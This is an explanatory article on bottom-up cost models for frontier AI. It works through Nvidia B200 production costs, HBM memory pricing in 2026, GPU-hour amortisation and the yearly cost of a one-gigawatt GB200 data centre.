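# Bottom-Up Engineering Cost Models for Frontier AI Training and Inference

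## What a bottom-up cost model is

A bottom-up cost model estimates the cost of artificial intelligence by adding up the prices of components such as silicon wafers, memory chips, servers, buildings and electricity, then dividing the total by the amount of work the machines do. People mostly build these models to estimate the cost of training a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its day) or of running it for users, which is called inference. AI companies seldom publish either figure, but outsiders know a good deal about hardware prices and power consumption and can use them to make an estimate.

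A top-down estimate starts from a total, such as a company's yearly spending, or extends a past spending trend. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used both bottom-up and top-down methods in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. For the bottom-up part, they priced the hardware and energy behind 41 models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and found that training costs at the frontier had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They then extended that trend to estimate that the most expensive publicly announced model at the start of 2027 would cost about $1 billion. The 2027 estimate doesn't use 2027 chip prices, so it holds only if whatever drove past growth continues. Bottom-up estimates tend to go wrong by leaving out costs. The paper lists two such omissions among its limitations, the data-centre building and the cost of acquiring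 training data.

### The cost chain

The chain starts in a chip factory, where TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, prints them onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into separate chips, or dies. The share of dies that work is the die yield. A low yield makes each working die more expensive because the wafer costs the same regardless. Advanced packaging, which TSMC offers under the name CoWoS, then joins processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one unit. The HBM sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The finished unit is an accelerator, a chip for AI computation such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU.

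Production cost is what a part costs its maker. The gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production cost, so price equals production cost divided by one minus the margin. TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026. *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that the margin fell slightly in the third quarter as TSMC shipped more of its newest chips. Nvidia reported 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October. At margins of 67.7% and 74.8%, a dollar of TSMC's production cost becomes $3.10 on Nvidia's bill and about $12 in the price Nvidia's customer pays. Because one firm's price is the next firm's cost, an estimate has to state whose cost it measures. These margins are company-wide averages, and the margin on any single chip may differ.

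Cottier and colleagues had no sale price for Google's TPUs, for example, because Google had not sold any at the time. They estimated the cost of a fourth-generation TPU at $2,203 based on estimates of what it costs to manufacture an Nvidia chip, and at $12,119 based on the price of a comparable GPU. Google's true cost probably lay between the two, since the low figure leaves out research and development and the high one includes another company's markup. Cottier and colleagues used the geometric mean, about $5,200.

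An accelerator has to be installed in a server with ordinary processors, memory and network links. Cottier and colleagues estimated from old Nvidia price lists that a server costs 1.64 times as much as the GPUs inside it. Networking the servers into a cluster multiplies the cost by another 1.23. Together these factors roughly double the chip price, so a $20,000 chip means about $40,000 of hardware per accelerator. The added cost includes margins for server assemblers and network suppliers, and a further margin for Nvidia, which also sells servers and switches.

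SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, has published newer prices. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs at $190,000, or $250,000 with storage and networking. It puts a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer GPUs, at $3.1 million, or $3.9 million all in, which is about $54,000 per GPU. These prices are for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Smaller buyers pay more. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) found that one Nvidia network switch could cost a neocloud, a young company that mainly rents out GPUs, twice what a hyperscaler pays. However, a 94% higher networking cost raised the all-in capital cost by only 10%.

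The cluster then needs a building, cooling and a grid connection, and construction firms, utilities and sometimes a landlord add their margins. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the total capital cost of a data centre at $4.5 million per NVL72 rack, including about $3 million for the rack itself, and the running cost at $190,000 a year. Part of the electricity never reaches the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as total facility power divided by the power that reaches the equipment. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) gives a 2024 world average of 1.56, against 1.1 at some of the largest sites. As Computer Architecture Today points out, the ratio improves when the equipment draws more electricity for the same job, so a low PUE doesn't prove that the computing is efficient.

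Overhead is a smaller share of cost for AI hardware than for ordinary servers. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, compared two servers in rented space. The ordinary server cost $220 a month to host and $301 a month in capital, while the GPU server cost $1,871 to host and $7,025 in capital.

The usual unit of computing cost is the GPU-hour, one accelerator available for one hour. Many AI developers rent their GPU-hours, and the price they pay includes the cloud company's margin. Nishball and colleagues calculated that a neocloud would need to charge $4.92 per GPU-hour for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system to earn 15.6% a year over five years. They also calculated that a customer could pay up to $12.25 before an older GPU became the better deal. A cost model therefore gives the minimum rent, and the market sets the actual rent somewhere above it. Short-term rents can be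 far above cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* finds that a year of on-demand rent for an NVL72 rack exceeds the entire capital cost plus a year's running cost, which implies a rent of more than $7.40 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis notes that when a broker or marketplace arranges the rental, the customer may not see what cut it takes.

The last step uses the cost of a GPU-hour to calculate the cost of a training run or of serving tokens (words or fragments of words). For a training run, the modeller multiplies the number of GPU-hours by the cost of each. Patel and Nishball's 2025 benchmark assumed $1.42 per H100-hour before any rental margin, which put the cost of training a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 54.2 cents per million tokens. The original run used 300 billion tokens, which would cost about $162,000 at that rate. That covers only the final training run, which produces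 the released model, and not the experiments before it. For inference, the modeller divides the hourly cost by the number of tokens served in the hour. The AI developer adds the last margin in the chain when it sells those tokens. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% within a few months of 2026.

### From purchase price to hourly cost

Hardware outlives the job it was bought for, so a cost model must specify how much of the hardware's price to charge to that job. The acquisition cost is the full up-front price, and the amortised cost is the part charged to one period or training run. Cottier and colleagues put the acquisition cost of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million, twenty times their $40 million figure for the training run, which includes energy. A company needs something like the acquisition cost to decide whether it can enter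 the business, and the amortised cost to work out whether an AI model paid for itself.

The simplest way to amortise is to divide the price by the years of service. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) does this over three years and adds power and a 3% maintenance charge. The trouble is that the method treats money as free, when a buyer must either borrow it or forgo the return from investing it elsewhere. The capital recovery factor corrects for this. It is the yearly charge per dollar of capital, for a service life of n years and a discount rate r:

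capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

The formula comes from equating the purchase price with the sum of equal yearly payments, each discounted to today. In UL's *Capital Recovery Factor* example, a rate of 7% over five years gives a factor of 0.2439, so five yearly payments of $243.90 repay a $1,000 loan.

At $40,000 of hardware per accelerator and a factor of 0.24, the value Epoch AI uses for servers in its model of a one-gigawatt data centre, the annual charge is $9,600. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to $1.10 an hour if the hardware is always in use and $1.57 per hour of use if it is in use 70% of the time. Service life affects the cost more than the interest rate does. At 7% interest, a three-year life raises the factor to 0.38 and a seven-year life lowers it to 0.19. With a five-year life, raising the rate to 13%, which Patel and Nishball assumed in 2023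 for a GPU cloud's debt, increases the factor only to 0.28.

Adding operating costs to the yearly capital charge gives the total cost of ownership, though definitions vary. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) adds the purchase price to the discounted operating costs of the whole service life, then divides by all the GPU-hours delivered. Under that definition, the $40,000 of hardware costs $0.91 an hour over five fully used years, rather than $1.10, because the definition excludes the cost of capital on the hardware.

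*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how cloud companies bill for AI reasoning, includes a complete cost model that can be redone by hand. It starts with a $285,000 eight-GPU server, adds 18% for networking and storage, and spreads the total over five years at an annual rate of 9.33%, which makes the yearly cost 0.259 times the total.

| Yearly cost of one server | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
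| Hardware | $285,000 × 1.18 × 0.259 | $87,200 |
| Operations | 3.5% of $336,300 | $11,800 |
| Hosting | $150 a month × 12 × 10.2 kW × 1.1 | $20,200 |
| Total | | $119,200 |

Dividing by eight GPUs and 8,760 hours gives $1.70 per GPU-hour. The paper assumes that the GPUs are busy 70% of the time, which raises the cost to $2.43 per busy hour, which it rounds to $2.40. At 90% the cost would be $1.90, and at 50% it would be $3.40. The share of time the GPUs are busy affects the cost far more than electricity, which adds only about 20 cents an hour at the paper's price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour with the server at full power.

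### Three meanings of utilization

Utilization is the share of capacity in use, and writers on AI costs apply the word to three different capacities.

Utilization sometimes means power drawn as a share of the equipment's rated maximum. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that GPU servers will average 60% to 80% of rated power between 2024 and 2028. Epoch AI's 71% is this kind of figure. It belongs only in the electricity bill, because a chip that draws less power costs just as much to buy.

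Utilization can also mean the share of hours sold or, for an owner, the share of hours at work. The worked examples use 70% in this sense. The Berkeley laboratory estimates that GPU servers do useful work 75% to 85% of the time, and idle servers still draw about a fifth of their rated power. The model divides the whole capital charge by the share of hours sold or at work.

In its strictest sense, utilization means model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the calculations a model performs as a share of the chip's theoretical peak. Smolaks reports an MFU of 35% to 45% even for well-optimized training. Patel and Nishball found that Nvidia's improvements to its own software raised MFU from 34% to 54% during 2024 on the same 128 GPUs. In a cost model, MFU belongs in the step that calculates how many GPU-hours a training run needs.

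The percentage that common monitoring tools display differs from all three. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU utilization*, these tools show a chip as busy even if only one of its compute units is working.

Mixing these up can cause large errors in cost estimates. Suppose the $1.10 GPU works 80% of the hours and reaches 40% of its peak while working. It then delivers 32% of its rated arithmetic, so an hour's worth of peak arithmetic costs $3.42. An analyst who uses the 71% power figure instead of the 32% gets $1.54, less than half as much. An analyst can also overstate the cost by a factor of 2.5 by dividing the GPU-hours a training run actually consumed by an MFU of 40%, because those hours already reflect the slower arithmetic.

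Failures also add to the cost, since a crashed job wastes hours that the customer has already paid for. Smolaks cites a Meta training run on 16,384 GPUs that suffered 419 component failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers call the useful work that remains after such losses goodput. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) compared cloud providers at the same hourly price and found that the better-run ones cost 5% to 15% less for large training jobs. There was almost no difference for inference on single servers, where other machines can take over a failed server's requests.

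### Who publishes these models

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes its data-centre model as a free spreadsheet, and several of its researchers co-wrote the training-cost paper with Cottier. It studies public questions, such as how fast training costs are growing and who can still afford them. SemiAnalysis sells its models. The page for its *AI Cloud TCO Model* lists cloud operators choosing which accelerators to buy, investors and lenders judging those operators, and AI developers deciding when to sign a long rental contract. Stockbrokers estimate what chips cost to produce because a chip designer's margin affects its share value. AI developers occasionally estimate their own costs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it put the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million.

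These publishers use one another's estimates, so two models that agree may share an input. Epoch AI takes its server prices from SemiAnalysis, and Cottier and colleagues used a chip-cost estimate from the broker Raymond James. Some publishers also have a customer with a stake in the result. In *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster*, the cloud company Nebius presents a comparison it commissioned from SemiAnalysis, in which Nebius was the cheapest in all three scenarios.

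## The production cost of one Nvidia B200 chip

The B200 is a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. It is a good first test of bottom-up costing because it has few parts and outsiders know roughly what each one costs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives figures for the logic dies, the memory, the packaging and the losses when packaging fails. The remaining cost, about $500, covers power-delivery hardware, a circuit board, and final assembly and testing.

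| Component | Epoch AI's estimate | Redone by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $900 | $872 |
| 192 GB of memory | $2,900 | $2,880 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | $938 |
| Other parts | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $6,400 | $6,290 |

The right-hand column uses a single likely value for each input and Epoch AI's figures for packaging and other parts. These are all costs to Nvidia, including its suppliers' margins. The total covers one finished accelerator, but not the server around it, software or chip design.

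### Two dies from a $17,000 wafer

A B200 contains two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each. TSMC makes them on a process called 4NP, and Epoch AI estimates that a 300-millimetre wafer costs $17,000. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer of diameter d, where each die has area S, is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. With d = 300 and S = 800, the terms are 88.4 and 23.6, which leaves about 65 dies.

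Some of the 65 dies have defects. Epoch AI takes 60% as the most likely yield, so about 39 work, and each working die costs $17,000 / 39, or $436. The chip needs two, so its dies cost $872.

Large dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any falls exponentially with area. A 60% yield at 800 square millimetres then corresponds to about 0.064 defects per square centimetre, and a die half the size would yield 77%. Nvidia nonetheless makes its dies about as big as TSMC's machines can print in one exposure. According to *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024), problems with TSMC's first 3-nanometre process kept Nvidia from shrinking its circuits for this generation, so it doubled the silicon area instead.

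Doubling the silicon was cheap. The part of the chip that does the computing accounts for less than 15% of the production cost.

### Memory and failed packages

The B200 carries 192 GB of HBM3E, the newest generation of HBM when the chip came out. The H100 had 80 GB of an older type. At $15 per gigabyte, the B200's memory costs $2,880. TechInsights (2025), a firm that dismantles electronics to identify the parts, found eight stacks from the Korean company SK hynix, each with eight memory dies on top of a controller die. Each stack therefore holds 24 GB and costs about $360, nearly as much as a working processor die.

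TSMC then joins the dies and stacks on one base using CoWoS-L, a version of CoWoS in which small silicon bridges set into an organic layer carry signals between the parts. Older versions use a single sheet of silicon as the base. Patel and colleagues explain that these sheets become hard to handle as packages grow, which lowers the yield. TechInsights identified the B200's processor as the first commercial product to use CoWoS-L, so TSMC had little experience with it when production began.

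When a finished package fails its test, Nvidia loses everything inside it, because the joints between the parts are microscopic and permanent, so even a good memory stack can't be removed and reused. At a packaging yield of 80%, 100 sets of dies and memory produce 80 good chips. The 100 sets cost $375,200, which is $3,752 per set but $4,690 per good chip. The $938 difference is the packaging yield loss.

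In general:

production cost = (dies + memory) / packaging yield + packaging + other parts

Only the first two items are divided by the yield. The other parts are not, because assemblers attach them after the package has passed its test. The packaging cost is not divided by the yield either, because of how Epoch AI calculated it.

### The packaging figure is top-down

TSMC does not publish what it charges to package a B200, so Epoch AI started from the share of TSMC's revenue that comes from advanced packaging. It estimated that CoWoS made up 70% to 85% of that revenue and that Nvidia accounted for 63% to 70% of the CoWoS portion. It then divided the result by the 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell chips it expected Nvidia to ship. Those are working chips, so the figure already includes the cost of failed attempts, and dividing by the yield would count that cost twice.

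Reported figures for Nvidia's share of CoWoS are based on wafer counts, but Nvidia's packages are bigger and more complicated than most, so Epoch AI multiplied Nvidia's revenue share by a factor between 1.0 and 1.3. It also assumed that Blackwell Ultra, the later version of the chip, costs 25% to 40% more to package.

The calculation can also be run backwards. At $1,100 each, packaging 4.75 million chips costs $5.2 billion. With every share at its midpoint, and ignoring the Ultra premium, that implies TSMC earned about $8.8 billion from advanced packaging. The packaging cost per chip falls to about $780 if the shares, the factor and the number of chips are all at the ends of their ranges that make it lowest, and rises to about $1,510 if they are all at the opposite ends.

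Timing could add another error. In later work, Epoch AI assumed that a chip is packaged about eight weeks before it is sold. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has been doubling every year, or growing about 11% every eight weeks. Dividing a year's packaging revenue by the same year's shipments would then overstate the cost per chip by about $120.

So one line of the best-known bottom-up chip estimate comes from a company total. That's a reasonable way to fill a gap, but it can't show how the cost would change if TSMC raised its prices or Nvidia changed the design. Epoch AI has since moved to a component method. Its dataset on chip components, released in May 2026, uses the price of a packaging wafer, the number of packages on it and the yield.

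### How the simulation treats unknown inputs

Nvidia and its suppliers keep most of these numbers private, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range. Die yield, for example, has a triangular distribution, which peaks at 60% and falls linearly to zero at 40% and 70%. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one random value for every input, calculates the cost of a chip, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of possible costs and an average.

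The average cost is higher than the cost at the most likely values because low yields add more than high yields save. A die yield of 40% adds $436 to the cost of the two dies, while 70% saves only $125. Averaged over the triangular distribution, the dies cost about $935 rather than $872. Averaging over the memory price and packaging yield in the same way, with the packaging yield centred on 80%, brings the total to about $6,480. Epoch AI's rounded estimate of $6,400 lies between that total and the hand calculation.

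A simulation also avoids exaggerating the uncertainty. A B200 would cost $4,900 to produce if every input took its most favorable value and $9,000 if every input took its least favorable, but both extremes are very unlikely. If the inputs vary independently, a rough calculation puts 90% of simulated costs within about $700 of the average.

The simulation's weak assumption is that packaging yield and die yield are independent. Epoch AI notes that Blackwell's packaging yields were low early in production and have since improved, and die yields usually improve over the same months. Both yields were probably low for the first batches, so those chips would have cost more than the simulation's typical result.

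### Which inputs move the total

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest of the hand calculation alone.

| Input | From | To | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $16,000 | $20,000 | $6,230 to $6,480 |
| Die yield | 70% | 40% | $6,130 to $6,830 |
| Memory price per GB | $14 | $17 | $6,050 to $6,770 |
| Packaging cost | $780 | $1,510 | $5,970 to $6,700 |
| Packaging yield | 95% | 65% | $5,550 to $7,370 |
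| Memory price per GB, doubled | $15 | $30 | $6,290 to $9,890 |

The wafer prices are from Epoch AI's component dataset, in which the median price of TSMC's 4-nanometre wafers is $18,500. The original estimate treated the wafer price as known, but this made little difference, since even a $20,000 wafer would add less than $200 to the chip's cost.

Packaging yield matters most within Epoch AI's ranges, because it scales the cost of both the dies and the memory and its range, 65% to 95%, is very wide. Epoch AI puts the loss from failed packages at $420 to $1,700, which corresponds to packaging yields of about 90% and 69%, respectively.

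But the memory price could vary more than any other input. Doubling it adds $2,880 of memory per chip, and because a fifth of all packages fail, Nvidia has to buy a quarter more memory than it ships, so the full increase is $3,600. Die yield would have to fall to 14% to raise the cost as much. At 80% packaging yield, a B200 costs $2,690 to produce, plus $240 for each dollar of the memory price per gigabyte.

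### Memory prices in 2026

Published prices for HBM3E in 2026 differ by a factor of two. Nvidia negotiates privately with each supplier, usually a year ahead, and the published figures come from analysts and unnamed industry sources.

The lowest contract price for HBM3E comes from the Korean newspaper Chosun, which reported that a 12-layer stack sold to Nvidia in the $300 range, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix 'drastically' raises next-gen HBM4 supply price*. Such a stack holds 36 GB, so the price was about $8 to $11 per gigabyte. The highest comes from the broker Fubon, which put Nvidia's cost at $17 to $18 per gigabyte for HBM3E and $31 to $32 for HBM4, the next generation, according to TrendForce News' *Samsung, SK hynix's HBM4 Push Puts HBM, General Memory Pricing* (2026).

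*TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports that TrendForce, a market research firm, puts the average HBM price in 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit, or $13.36 per gigabyte, across all buyers and generations. HBM4 made up 31% of shipments and sold for $16.40 per gigabyte or more. If TrendForce counts shipments in gigabits, the older generations must have averaged $12 per gigabyte or less.

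| Memory price | Per GB | Cost of one B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosun's report | $8 to $11 | $4,700 to $5,350 |
| TrendForce's 2026 average | $13.36 | $5,900 |
| Epoch AI's most likely value | $15 | $6,290 |
| Fubon's estimate for Nvidia | $17 to $18 | $6,770 to $7,010 |
| TrendForce's 2027 forecast | $29.60 | $9,790 |

A B200 made in 2026 therefore probably costs Nvidia between $5,500 and $7,000, and Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 still looks about right. Even if Fubon is correct, higher packaging yields may have offset the increase. At $17.50 per gigabyte of memory and a 90% packaging yield, the total is $6,300.

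Annual contracts explain this stability despite the severe memory shortage of 2026. Nvidia opened talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, and the initial prices were well below those of 2025. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that suppliers then renegotiated, and forecasts only a slight rise in HBM3E prices from 2025.

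Buyers without a contract paid much more. TrendForce News' *HBM3E Spot Prices Said to Be 4–5× LTA Levels* (2026) gives a price of $2,100 for a 36 GB stack on the spot market, where buyers pay the going rate for immediate delivery. At that price, about $58 per gigabyte, a B200 would cost about $16,700 to make. The report also puts the spot price at four to five times the long-term contract price, which implies a contract price of about $12 to $15 per gigabyte, close to the TrendForce average.

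Analysts cited in August expected HBM contract prices to rise by more than 50% in 2027, and UBS forecast 79%. By November TrendForce was forecasting a 122% increase, to an average of $3.70 per gigabit. Part of the reason is that a gigabit of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabit of ordinary memory, which has become very profitable. If HBM3E prices follow the average, a B200 will cost about $9,800 to make.

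Newer chips are more exposed to memory prices. The B300 (Blackwell Ultra) carries 288 GB, so each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $360 to its cost. The rise from TrendForce's 2026 average price to its 2027 forecast would add $3,900 to the cost of a B200 and $5,850 to that of a B300. Epoch AI estimates that, before these increases, memory's share of component spending on chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Chip designers can respond by using less memory. TrendForce expects eight-layer HBM4 stacks to overtake twelve-layer ones in the second half of 2027, so a model that holds memory per chip fixed may overstate the increase in cost.

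### Other estimates

The best-known alternative to Epoch AI's estimate is an earlier one from the broker Raymond James. In March 2024, when Nvidia announced the B200, Raymond James put the chip's production cost at more than $6,000 and the H100's at $3,320. TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000* repeated both figures without a breakdown.

Epoch AI's prices account fairly well for the cost difference between the B200 and the H100. A B200 has one more large die than an H100 and 112 GB more memory. At $436 for the die and $15 per gigabyte, the extra parts cost $2,116, or $2,645 after allowing for packaging failures. Adding that to Raymond James's cost estimate for the H100 gives $5,965. This calculation checks only the difference between the chips, so any error in the H100 estimate carries over to the total.

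SemiAnalysis sells its B200 cost figures to subscribers, but Patel and colleagues put the H100's gross margin above 85% in the free part of their article. A production cost of $3,320 for the H100 is consistent with that, because TechRadar gives the chip's peak selling price as $25,000 to $40,000, which makes the margin 87% to 92%.

TechInsights' teardown confirms the number of dies, the number of memory stacks and who made them, so the quantities in Epoch AI's estimate are reliable. A teardown can't reveal prices or yields, which are the inputs that matter in the sensitivity table.

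The estimates agree to within about 10%, but they may share inputs, because Epoch AI drew on analysts' component estimates and on prices based on teardowns.

### Nvidia's margin on the chip

Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, told CNBC in March 2024 that a Blackwell chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, a production cost of $6,400 gives a gross margin of 79% to 84%. An error of $1,000 in the production cost would change the margin by only about three percentage points.

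The selling price is a bigger weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000* reports that Huang later said the price would vary, since Nvidia prefers to sell whole systems. A large customer may never see a price for the chip alone. At $25,600 per chip, the margin would be 75%, the same as Nvidia's overall margin.

Nvidia's company-wide margin is lower, at 74.8% in the October quarter and 73.4% a year earlier. Epoch AI attributes most of the gap to the servers and racks that Nvidia sells around its chips, which include parts that probably have lower margins. Suppose a $35,000 chip comes with $10,000 of other equipment on which Nvidia earns 50%. The customer pays $45,000, the production cost is $11,400, and the margin on the bundle is 74.7%. The $10,000 and the 50% are invented to show how little extra equipment it takes to lower the margin this much.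 Products outside the Blackwell line also affect the average. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that sales of older Hopper chips to China were lowering the margin.

On the same call, Kress said that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected. She forecast that the company's margin would bottom out at 71% to 72%, then settle at 72% to 73% in the following financial year, once Nvidia's price increases took effect. Nvidia repeated the 71% to 72% forecast in November. In the component model, the margin on a $35,000 B200 similarly drops from 82% to 72% at TrendForce's 2027 memory price. If Nvidia charged 15% more, the margin would recover to 76%.

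That increase is realistic. TrendForce News' *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia planned to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027. It also cites a Fubon estimate that Nvidia could keep a gross margin of 75% to 80% on its newest systems by passing memory costs on to customers.

### Development cost

These margins exclude the cost of designing the chip. Huang told CNBC that the research and development budget for the Blackwell generation was "probably something like $10 billion", according to The FPS Review. Spread over the 4.5 to 5.0 million chips in Epoch AI's packaging calculation, that is $2,000 to $2,200 each, which would raise the cost of a B200 to about $8,500 and cut the margin to between 72% and 79%. If Nvidia sells 10 million Blackwell chips, the design cost falls to $1,000 each. The design cost per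 chip depends on sales that haven't happened yet, which is a good reason to keep it out of the production cost.

Accountants also leave research spending out of production cost. They deduct it after calculating gross margin, as an operating expense. Nvidia's total operating expenses were only $9.2 billion in the October quarter, or 8% of revenue.

Whether to include development cost depends on the question. Epoch AI uses its production costs to estimate how many chips Nvidia holds in stock, because companies value inventory at what it cost to make. Nvidia had $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026. If three-quarters of that was GPUs at $6,400 each, that would be about a million chips, and adding development cost would make the count too low. A company deciding whether to design its own accelerator has to count development cost in full. At Epoch AI's production cost and a price of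 $35,000, it would save $28,600 on every chip it made instead of bought, and would need about 350,000 chips to recover $10 billion in development cost.

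## The yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre

Nvidia prefers to sell Blackwell chips inside complete systems, so models of large data centres count racks instead of chips. The usual unit is the GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 B200 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors and the switches that link them. It draws up to 130 kilowatts (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, 2024). A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, enough to power several thousand of these racks or about a million American homes. Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt during 2026 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025).

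### The price of a rack

SemiAnalysis's price of $3.1 million for the GB200 rack is no longer a good guide to what companies pay for new racks. Morgan Stanley estimates that the later GB300 rack costs about $4 million and its successor, the Vera Rubin rack, about $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026.

One Nvidia Vera Rubin rack costs an estimated $7,803,148, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. Memory accounts for $2,001,600 of that, 435% more than in the GB300 rack. Nvidia charges $55,000 for each of the 72 GPUs. According to Longport, GPUs fell from 65% of the rack's cost to 51%, while circuit boards rose from about $35,000 to $117,000 because the new design has more boards with more layers.

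| Part | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $2.60 million | $3.96 million | $1.36 million |
| Memory | $0.37 million | $2.00 million | $1.63 million |
| Circuit boards | $0.04 million | $0.12 million | $0.08 million |
| Everything else | $0.99 million | $1.72 million | $0.73 million |
| Total | $4.00 million | $7.80 million | $3.80 million |

Memory accounts for 43% of the increase and the GPUs for 36%. The GPU figure for the older rack is the least certain, because Longport's 65% is for the GB200 but the table applies it to the GB300. The memory row covers both HBM4 and LPDDR5X, the ordinary low-power memory beside the processors, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*.

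The broker Bernstein expects a Vera Rubin rack to cost $9.1 million. According to Zafar in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, Bernstein assumes that HBM4 will triple in price to $53 per gigabyte in 2027 and that Nvidia will pass the cost on. A Rubin GPU carries 288 GB, so tripling the price adds about $730,000 per rack before any markup. That is a little over half of the $1.3 million gap between the two estimates, so the rest must come from a markup on the memory or from other parts. The $53 is far above the 2027 average of $29.60 that TrendForce forecasts for all HBM, so Bernstein's rack price looks like the high end of the range.

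These are the prices buyers pay, and the parts cost Nvidia far less. TrendForce (2026) cites an estimate from the broker GF Securities that the materials in a Vera Rubin rack cost $2.1 million. Press reports call both this figure and Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million a "bill of materials", but Morgan Stanley counts the GPUs at Nvidia's selling price. A $2.1 million cost implies a gross margin of 73% on a $7.8 million rack and 77% on a $9.1 million one, close to Nvidia's overall margin. GF Securities also estimates that memory would make up 29% of the $2.1 million, while Nvidia would prefer 20%. To reach 20% by buying less memory, Nvidia would have to cut its memory spending by almost 40%. It may start by fitting smaller memory modules beside each processor.

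### Epoch AI's model

Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published the best-documented public estimate in May 2026. They modelled a site owned by an American hyperscaler, with one gigawatt of computing equipment, GB200 racks throughout and all its electricity from the grid. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the up-front cost into $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, land and utility works.

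Epoch AI's $26 billion estimate is easy to reproduce. Network switches and management machines add about 14% to the servers' power draw, so each 130-kilowatt rack uses 148 kilowatts of the site's capacity, and a gigawatt supports about 6,750 racks. At SemiAnalysis's all-in price of $3.9 million each, the racks cost $26.3 billion. This confirms Epoch AI's arithmetic but not the price, because both calculations use SemiAnalysis's figures.

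For its construction estimate, Epoch AI took building costs from an index that the consultancy Turner & Townsend publishes for major American markets and added 7% to 10% for liquid cooling. For land, it worked out the ratio of acres to megawatts at 18 large sites. It priced the substations from a grid operator's cost guide and the fibre-optic cable by the kilometre.

Epoch AI converted these sums into a yearly cost by applying a capital recovery factor of 0.24 to the servers and network and 0.13 to the buildings, which last longer. The next table redoes the calculation, splitting the $26 billion between servers and networking in proportion to SemiAnalysis's rack prices.

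| Item | Up-front cost | Factor | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $20.7 billion | 0.24 | $4.96 billion | 57% |
| Network | $5.3 billion | 0.24 | $1.28 billion | 15% |
| Buildings, land and utility works | $12 billion | 0.13 | $1.56 billion | 18% |
| Electricity | | | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, tax and water | | | $0.31 billion | 4% |
| Total | $38 billion | | $8.70 billion | |

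Epoch AI's own total is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, with servers making up 60%. The difference from the table comes partly from rounding and partly from land. Because land doesn't wear out, Epoch AI counts only the return that the money spent on it could have earned elsewhere, while the table applies the same factor to land as to buildings.

The smaller items involve a lot of guesswork. For staff, Epoch AI used a consultancy's headcount and salaries from a jobs website. It assumed no sales tax, because most states exempt data-centre equipment, and estimated property-tax discounts from the deals large sites have reported. Large errors in these items would barely change the total. Microsoft's 400-megawatt Fairwater site in Wisconsin, for example, will employ about 500 people, which is high for the industry. At the same ratio and with salaries of $120,000, staff for a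 one-gigawatt site would cost $150 million a year, less than 2% of the total.

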